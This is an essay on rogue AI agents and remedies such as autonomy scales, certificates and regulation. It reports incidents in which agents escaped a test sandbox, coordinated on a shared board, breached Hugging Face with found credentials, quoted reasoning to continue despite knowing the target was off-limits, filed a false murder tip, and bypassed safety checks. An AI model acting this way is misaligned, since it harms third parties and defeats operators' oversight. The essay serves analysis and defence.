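# Limiting the autonomy of AI agents, and the proposal for a digital immune system against rogue agents

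## Rogue agents and the incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions on computers. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent opens web pages, runs commands, edits files and sends messages. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, and can continue for days. Businesses have connected agents to their code, email and finance systems. In 2026 several agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter, and legislators, AI companies and security researchers have since argued over how to prevent more break-ins.

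An agent needs four things to act: a model, tools, credentials and computing power. The model does the reasoning. It consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Tools connect the model to other systems, such as a browser, a shell (a program that carries out typed commands) or an account on some service. Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens, let the agent into systems that are closed to the public. Every step uses computing power, which somebody has to own or rent. An agent cannot run without weights or computing power. Without tools it can only produce text, and without credentials it can reach only public systems, unless it finds a way around the access controls.

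Most agents have a developer, who trains the model, and an operator, who starts the agent and gives it its goal and access. Sometimes one company is both, as when a developer tests its own model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or switch them off, and it may never learn who runs them.

An agent's capability is what it is able to do. Its autonomy is how much it may do without a person's decision or approval, and an autonomy level is a position on a stated scale of that freedom. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* makes the same distinction between what an agent can do and what its owner allows. A mediocre agent that can act freely in a company's mailboxes has a lot of autonomy and little capability. An excellent agent that must ask before every command is highly capable but has little autonomy. The operator chooses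 the autonomy level, but a capable enough agent can take more freedom than it was granted by getting past the barriers meant to restrict it.

A rogue agent is one that acts outside what its operator authorised, whatever the cause. The term does not imply intention, malice or a wish to escape.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case began in a test at OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, and ended inside the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from two documents published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report describes what its agents did and when. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents reasoned and worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that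 measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to break into a target program through one particular flaw. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests and answers. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, to contain the agents.

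There were signs of trouble by May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant only to distribute software packages. By 26 May, some of them had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the server unavailable, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it had found, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning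 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), concluded that the company had missed several chances to act.

By 8 July, the new batch of agents had reached the public internet through a different flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, some with enough budget to run for days, and each was supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 reached a new shared message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and posted them to the board.

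The attack itself ran from 11 to 13 July, over a weekend and into the Monday. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part. By Wijk and colleagues' estimate some 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can use commercially (with the classifiers on). According to OpenAI the agents

- ran their own commands on 41 of the production servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and took full control of at least one underlying machine;
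- gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and created a privileged workload in a second one;
- obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents went from a first foothold on a single server to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used four accounts on four other companies' services, two of them for relay or storage.

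OpenAI's defences did little to end the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It did not know which model was behind the agent or whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert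 went off inside OpenAI because agents had attacked the company's research infrastructure. Investigators traced the activity to an outside account where agents had stored files, found Hugging Face credentials among them, and called Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up. The matching credentials, along with a server name and an account that appeared in both investigations, linked the two cases. OpenAI made the attribution public on 21 July.

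Nine days passed after the first break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with that model family was shut down and the weights were locked away, but another copy from the family was found on 29 July, still in light use.

OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that the agents had broken in to get solutions to the test, but this explanation did not hold up well. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate winning answers for any task. They held back because they assumed, from the published paper on ExploitGym, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. Most of the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour were mainly looking for information about this scorer, while about 30% were mainly looking for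 solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists dated corrections to the companies' early statements, including one that softened the original wording about answer keys.

Both documents have weaknesses. OpenAI is reporting on itself, and the second investigation did not check its damage figures because the extent of the compromise was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where flagged. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they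 say they can't rule out errors or deception in that analysis. The headline counts seem more reliable than the breakdown of motives because they rest largely on the message board's own records.

### Other incidents, and how often they come to light

In October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. An automated test had sent the model to randomly selected websites, including a police page about the case, where it used the tip form to claim it had seen someone who matched the description. The tip is dated 18 July. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that, according to police, a spam filter caught the tip before it reached an investigator, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and notified them on 7 October. The police called the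 81-day delay between the tip and the notification "unacceptable".

Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences, but had not expressly ruled out submitting forms, according to *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, Reporter.gr's Greek report on the company's own post. Anthropic counts the false murder tip among actions outside the intended scope. That seems right, since failing to forbid a false witness statement does not authorise one. But a program that checked each action against the written list might well have let the tip through. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) describes two clearer cases from the same disclosure, in which agents submitted a federal form after being told not to and used a flaw in a state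 website to get data without paying.

Another OpenAI agent broke into a national healthcare database in Australia while working on a research task. The case became public in September, according to ITPro. In a smaller incident, an agent used access it already had to empty a researcher's inbox against the researcher's wishes. That agent was built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run themselves and connect to their own accounts.

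Individual incidents don't show how often agents go rogue, and the setting of each one matters a great deal. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found in experiments that its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. OpenAI calls the work preliminary and has an obvious interest in the result, but the direction is plausible. Failure rates from stripped-down tests are not reliable estimates of how often a product fails in ordinary use.

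Public reports do not give a good count either. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, keeps a ledger of cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October it listed 59 cases, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. By comparison, nine days to an attribution was quick, and it depended on a victim that had a capable security team and published early. A vendor has reason to count generously, but the ledger includes only cases that somebody chose to make public, so the true number could easily be higher.

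### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, spoke of "the rogue agent". The agents had used a Modal customer's workload on their way to Hugging Face. Willison (2026), on whose blog Bubna's remark appears, files the episode under the milder label "accidental cyberattacks". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Some scholars object more generally that the agents only pursued badly specified goals, exploiting a loophole in the target people had set. On this view, calling the agents rogue blames a machine's character for a human design error.

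OpenAI's account of the training provides good evidence for this view. One agent was told to make a website post show a certain time but had no function for setting it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on to change the time, and was rewarded for it. OpenAI found that such probing increased during a training run that fed into the main model behind the attack. Impossible tasks also contributed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

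But the objection confuses the reward used in training with the instruction given for the task. The instruction clearly named the one flaw the agent should use and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent declined to join. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. A misspecified reward may well explain how the agents came to behave this way, but they had still been told what they were allowed to do.

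An agent can be defined as rogue if it exceeds what its operator authorised, whatever the cause. This definition is compatible with what each side gets right. It is also more useful to those who have to detect or stop the agent, because they may have to act before they know the cause. Hugging Face, for example, had to contain the intrusion before anyone could say anything about motives.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional that the Hugging Face agents of July were rogue but not sovereign. They never copied their weights or looked for their own computing power, so the models kept running on OpenAI's machines, which someone could have unplugged as a last resort. A self-sovereign agent, a term Ball takes from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song, pays for its own computing and can keep running without any human operator. Such an agent need not be rogue, since it could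 obey the law.

### Four test cases

The measures that could work against a rogue agent depend on who controls its weights and whether its operator wants it to stop. The possibilities fall into four cases.

1. **A deployed agent oversteps its permissions.** The operator is an ordinary user or company, wants the agent to behave, and can switch it off once the problem comes to light. The emptied inbox belongs here. So does a coding assistant described in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, on the word of the security vendor NordLayer. Its instructions pointed it to one access token in a file that also held production passwords, and over three weeks it sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten separate sessions. When the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, it collected every credential it could find in the computer's settings instead. The false murder tip fits best here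 too: it happened in a test, but Anthropic had sent the agent onto the live web, so there was nothing to escape from.

2. **An agent escapes a developer's test while its weights stay on the developer's machines.** This is the Hugging Face incident. The developer is able to end it at any time, and the difficulty lies in noticing. OpenAI needed until 19 July to see the activity that led it to the truth.

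3. **A hostile operator runs an agent on an open-weight model.** Strictly speaking such an agent is not rogue, since it does what its operator wants. It belongs in the set because the victim can't see the difference: for four days after its disclosure Hugging Face had no way of knowing whether it faced a criminal or somebody's runaway test. Here the developer can't revoke the model and the operator won't stop it. None of the incidents above is of this kind. OpenAI predicts that attackers will adopt groups of cooperating agents and use them deliberately, and tells companies to treat this as a credible near-term threat.

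4. **A self-sovereign agent.** There is no operator to order, fine or persuade, and the weights may sit with several hosting companies at once. No such agent is documented. Ball writes about them in the future tense, though he thinks today's best models may already have the necessary abilities, and he reports that people with money have told him they intend to release some on purpose. He calls their arrival inevitable. His grounds are that the abilities in question are the same ones that make agents useful, and that no developer can impose its safety training on all the others. That is a reasonable case for expecting attempts. It says less about whether such agents could earn enough to keep going, which Ball himself leaves open.

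### The two remedies

One answer is to limit agents' autonomy through laws, contracts or software that specify which actions need a person's approval, what access an agent may have and how long it may run unattended. Legislators have responded to the incidents with bills that propose such limits. The other answer is a digital immune system, a distributed set of programs that detect, isolate and remember harmful software or agents with little human involvement. In its ambitious form, it would be a shared network, so that what one company's detectors find out about an agent could protect the others. Limits work through the operator, so they suit the first two test cases but work poorly when the operator ignores them or doesn't exist. Detectors look at behaviour and need nobody's consent. In July, Hugging Face had a list of stolen credentials and a server name that pointed to OpenAI, but the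 two companies didn't share their findings until 20 July. A permanent system for exchanging such evidence might have saved several days. The risk is a false positive, where a legitimate agent or action is flagged as rogue, and a network that acts on its own findings would spread that mistake as fast as a correct warning.

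## Assigning an autonomy level to an agent

To limit an agent's autonomy, someone must first determine how much it has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, meaning the person or other AI agent that made the initial request.

This definition doesn't take into account which tools an agent can use. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching. Feng and colleagues treat the range of tools as a separate property, which they call agency, so that a rule can restrict either one without restricting the other.

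### The five levels

Each level takes its name from the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What the user can still control | Example from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Everything: the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan together and divide the tasks | The user can edit the agent's work and take it over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
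| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | The user can give feedback, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a credential or reaches a consequential action | The user can approve or refuse, and can set in advance which actions need approval | Devin |
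| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and decides everything | The user can read the logs and use an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

The level 1 label, "operator", is a little confusing because whoever starts an agent is its operator at any level. Levels 3 and 4 are also easy to mix up. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent writing a report on generative AI's effect on the US economy. At level 3, the agent asks the user what the report should achieve. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

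Real products mix features from several levels. A coding agent that writes its own plan but asks before every command has the division of work of level 4 and the safeguard of level 1. Feng and colleagues count consultation before every action as low autonomy, which seems right for safety, since the agent does nothing without the user. But people find the scale hard to apply. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried the five roles in the pilot of a survey of software developers. Participants found the options slow and hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

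*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, offers another five-level scale, which borrows from the levels of driving automation. Its levels combine how general the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can use. The unsupervised calculator would rank high on Feng and colleagues' scale but presumably low on this one, so a law or contract that mentions "level 4" has to name the scale. According to the brief, there is also no settled way to measure the levels.

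### Classifying a configuration

A level belongs to a configuration, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and surroundings. The definitions above suggest a procedure along these lines:

1. Write down the configuration, including the agent's credentials and any rules that let actions through unasked.
2. Choose a type of task and list the actions it involves. For each action, establish whether the agent waits for a person or goes ahead.
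3. Find out what happens when nobody answers. Some software continues after a delay, in which case the approval is optional.
4. Assign the level at which the agent can take its least supervised consequential action. An average would hide the action that matters.
5. Record separately what the agent could reach if it ignored its instructions, and which barriers stand in the way.
6. Repeat all this when the configuration changes.

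Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agents. A developer asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

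In the first configuration, the model is a level 1 agent. It can only suggest the delete command, which the developer must run. In the second, it is a level 4 agent. It can run commands but must ask before doing anything irreversible, so it lists and selects the branches on its own and stops before deleting them. The developer can prevent the mistake only by noticing that the list includes shared branches. In the third, it is a level 5 agent. The developer starts it in the evening and goes home, and the branches are gone by the time anyone reads the log. The model has the same weights and misreads the request in the same way in all three configurations, but only the first two give a person a chance to catch the mistake before the branches are deleted.

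Some companies routinely run agents overnight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), research agents at the self-driving company Nuro work through the night and return finished code for review by morning. They run in auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The five levels do not clearly account for a checker that is neither the user nor the agent. A night run still belongs at level 5, because no person makes decisions during it, but the checker should be included in the list of barriers.

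### Tests and certificates

Feng and colleagues prefer to find the level by experiment. They describe an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent works through a set of benchmark tasks with a person or a second AI available to help. The evaluator sets a pass mark. The helper does nothing in the first round, and an agent that passes counts as level 5. If the agent fails, the helper may approve or reject its actions in the next round (level 4), and then give advice in the round after that (level 3). The help increases until the agent passes, and the evaluator determines the level from a log of what the helper did. A level 1 agent would need five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect.

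The problem with this test is that it measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on the agent's ability. A clumsy agent could be rated level 2 because it fails without a collaborator, even if its operator leaves it alone with permission to delete files. The rating would be reassuring even though the agent needed more supervision than most. To check a limit, an evaluator has to see whether the agent stops where it should, including on tasks it could finish alone.

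The autonomy certificate, which Feng and colleagues propose as a use for their scale, comes closer to this. It would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party would issue it, which could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests of that claim, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

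Under the proposal, a certificate has no fixed expiry date but can lapse whenever the agent's technical specification or environment changes. Adding a tool for editing a database might be enough. The developer then repeats the procedure, which is faster if the change is minor. This is logical but demanding. Anthropic describes Claude Code as improving daily, and a certificate that lapsed with every update would be out of date most of the time. An issuer would have to decide which changes matter, and the proposal gives little guidance on that.

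### Reading the code and observing the use

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) assesses agents from their code, because running an agent to test it costs money and can do damage. It grades applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take, and how tightly its environment confines it. Three concern oversight: whether the interaction between agents follows a fixed course or at least has an end, whether the agents consult a human, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

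Much of the grading consists of looking up settings. AutoGen's parameter for human input, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and "never" earns the highest autonomy grade for that attribute. Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest grade for actions, which means they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest grade for operating without human input.

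The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.67 for the interaction between agents but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or tools from other frameworks. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, since the damage an agent can do depends largely on which actions it can take. Two applications also received opposite grades for human input despite having similar designs, in which one sub-agent involved a human and the others carried out the work without one.

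An agent's code can't show how people will use it either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines actual use through two sets of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) from customers who build on Claude. Claude itself rated the actions for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. The second set comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session and measure how long the agent works before it stops.

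Half of these stretches of work lasted under about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% are more informative about where autonomy is heading. The minimum length for that group rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also had to judge each sampled call in isolation and couldn't see what checks its customers had added. The figures describe one company's customers and predate the much more capable models of mid-2026.

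Each method suits a different user. Code inspection works before release but requires access to the code. Usage records show what an agent did, but only the provider has them, and only afterwards. Outsiders often have only documentation, so the level they assign mostly reflects the developer's own description of the product. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used public material to catalogue 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They included only agents at level 2 or above and recorded autonomy levels, approval requirements and emergency stops without testing the agents. They found no information for 227 of 1,350 entries, and only four of the companies gave substantive comments.

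### Whether people read what they approve

The safety of a level 4 agent depends on how well a person judges which of its actions to approve, and most of the evidence suggests that people do this poorly.

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. So the company commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers took part in a coding study without knowing which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

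Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Real users would probably do better, but they would have to do several times better for approval to count as a strong safeguard. The decline over a session is the more useful finding for a designer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the same effect, without testing human reviewers, and concludes that a guard that sends a reviewer five requests a day can protect better than one that sends five hundred.

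Even an attentive user can't properly assess many approval prompts, because they leave out necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a problem that better wording of the command wouldn't fix. An action that is harmless alone can complete something forbidden when combined with earlier actions, so the reviewer would have to know the history.

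In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear more about both. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, though people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness.

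In Anthropic's usage study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in, and it argues against rules that require approval for every action.

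The inference is plausible for the quality of the work, but weaker for rogue behaviour. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Neither reason involves an agent exceeding its permissions. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database, and users are unlikely to be awake to interrupt an agent running overnight.

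Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste or approach, but they show that people are considering the plans. Someone assigning an autonomy level could reasonably count an approval step only if the requests are rare and a person can understand them. Otherwise, an agent rated level 4 is in practice working at level 5.

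### Levels that drift, vary and combine

Permissions also tend to grow. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which permits nearly as much. The share with such rules was rising by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

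Users may give an agent more permissions without trusting it more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work. Whatever the motive, clicking "don't ask again" raises the agent's autonomy level on the user's machine, while the model, prompts and tools named in its certificate stay the same. An issuer would therefore have to certify the permission settings too, or require the developer to lock them.

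The same agent can also work at different autonomy levels on different tasks. In Anthropic's sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67% on the most complex, where more can go wrong. Human involvement probably fell because approving every step becomes impractical in a long task. Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied more between developers than between development activities, so a single label on a product will be wrong for many of its users.

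Assigning a level is even harder for groups of agents, because an agent's user can be another agent. A level 4 agent may have a level 5 agent as its approver, in which case both certificates are accurate but no human approves anything. Anthropic describes a related problem in its own system. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so the task looks fully authorised even if no person asked for it. Anthropic addresses this by checking the task when the first agent hands it over.

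Feng and colleagues expect that a system made up only of level 5 agents would be difficult to steer and audit, and suggest mixing levels. They discuss certificates mainly as a way to choose agents that work well together, which assumes that somebody designs the group. But nobody designed the group that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI had launched each agent to work alone. A certificate for a single agent would not have covered a shared message board. An evaluator would have to test many agents together, with whatever channels they could find between them.

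### How far autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability and also call autonomy a design decision. They argue that a developer can build an agent for any of the five levels using the same model, tools and environment.

The three configurations of the coding model support this view, and so does some of Anthropic's data. Claude Code's longest runs grew steadily longer across several model releases, without the jumps one would expect if capability alone determined their length. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. But it sees autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the product, rather than as the developer's decision. The model affects it by stopping to ask questions, which Claude Code does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The user affects it through the settings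 and habits described above.

A more serious objection is that an agent may obtain access nobody gave it. In the log behind Anthropic's account of auto mode, one agent hit a login error and searched the machine's settings for other credentials. Another repeated a failed deployment with an option that skips the safety check. In a later case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to set up a role with full administrative control. None of this took much skill. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for other ways to reach their goal after a refusal, and that this is often what the user wants.

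In such cases the agent works at a higher level than the one its developer chose, and how much higher depends on its capability. A weak agent that encounters a restriction will mostly remain within it. Feng and colleagues come close to addressing this problem when they discuss level 5 agents, whose careful development they think may be justified in a sandbox. OpenAI's test in July also relied on a sandbox, but the agents escaped from it.

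So the argument holds for the autonomy that a developer grants. Whether the agent can exceed that autonomy depends on the barriers around it, and a more capable model needs stronger ones. The procedure above therefore records separately what an agent could reach if it ignored its instructions. An evaluator could test this by giving the agent a task it cannot complete within its permissions, leaving a credential within reach, and seeing whether the agent stops or uses the credential.

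Of the four test cases, the scale works best for the deployed agent that oversteps its permissions, because the operator wants an accurate label and can act on it. For an agent in a developer's test, the assigned level describes the rules of the sandbox and is useless once the agent escapes. A hostile operator can run an open-weight model at level 5 and has no reason to apply for a certificate, although other services could refuse to deal with agents that lack one. The scale doesn't cover a self-sovereign agent, since even level 5 assumes a user who can switch the agent off.

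## What earlier rules on software achieved

Assigning an autonomy level to an agent doesn't oblige anyone to restrict it. Rules can, and legislators have decades of experience writing them for software. Laws affect how companies build and run self-driving cars, trading algorithms and medical software, all of which can do serious damage without a person approving each step. Encryption is a cautionary example, because the United States tried in the 1990s to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country and gave up most of the attempt in 2000.

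### Driving automation

Cars have the best-known autonomy scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in 2014, and the current edition is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels:

- Level 0, no driving automation: the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system either steers or controls the speed.
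- Level 2, partial automation: the system does both, while the driver watches the road.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request.
- Level 4, high automation: the system needs no human to fall back on, but still works only under certain conditions.
- Level 5, full automation: the system can drive wherever a human could.

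The most important boundary is between level 2, where the human still does part of the driving, and level 3, where the human does not. The levels are technical descriptions and have no legal force unless a law adopts them.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces the scale with a test that a vehicle either passes or fails. To pass, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally using a feature intended for that purpose. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The transport minister assesses this for particular locations and circumstances, so the same car could pass on motorways and fail in towns. A similar test for agents would avoid arguments about whether a product belongs at level 3 or level 4. It would establish only whether somebody is watching closely enough to step in, and for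 which tasks.

Each authorisation designates a company as the "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The company must be of good repute and in good financial standing. The authorisation takes effect when the minister enters it in a public register, along with the company's name.

The person in the driving seat then loses most of the responsibility. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this "user-in-charge" commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on. They remain liable for unpaid tolls, parking and what happens after they ignore a request to take over. They lose their protection if they tamper with the equipment so that the feature runs where it shouldn't. A car with nobody in a position to drive also needs a licensed company to oversee the journey.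 Using one without that oversight carries up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills someone.

A traffic infraction gives the minister grounds to vary, suspend or withdraw the company's authorisation, and the company may also face compliance notices and fines. For a business with thousands of cars, losing the authorisation is probably worse than a conviction for speeding. The criminal offences that apply to the company concern false or withheld safety information. Interface, the think tank whose five-level scale for agents appeared in the previous section, therefore goes too far in describing the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable for driving offences.

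The Act's rules for handing control back to a human are the ones an agent's designer could copy most directly. When a car asks its user to take over, the user must be able to perceive the request and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert the user again when the time runs out, and cope safely if they never respond. Applied to an agent that requests approval at midnight, the same standard would require it to leave everything in a safe state and stop if nobody answered.

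This authorisation scheme hasn't been tried on the road. The minister can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and those principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published its consultation on a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on 17 June. The law firm CMS expects the scheme in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

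A separate permit scheme for taxi-like services has allowed trials without a driver since 15 May 2026. But when Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service on 3 September, they used an older type of licence. That licence requires a driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. During a demonstration described in The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*, the driver briefly took over at an intersection near Big Ben. Transport for London said that no operator had yet begun the approval process for fully driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had hoped for a full London service by September, but it is now expected no earlier than 2027, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous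 taxis off US motorways*. The permit requirement has kept driverless taxis off London's streets so far, and no one can tell whether it makes driverless taxis safer until some are running.

California offers better evidence, because Waymo already operates there without drivers. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it makes over half a million trips a week.

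The permit let officials restrict an entire fleet at once, and only in the place where it was failing. But Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same kind of mistake, and the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and the company's own corrective measures. The department can forbid driving on freeways, but it depends on Waymo to repair the software, and its powers apply only in California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, though the order didn't require it.

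### Trading algorithms

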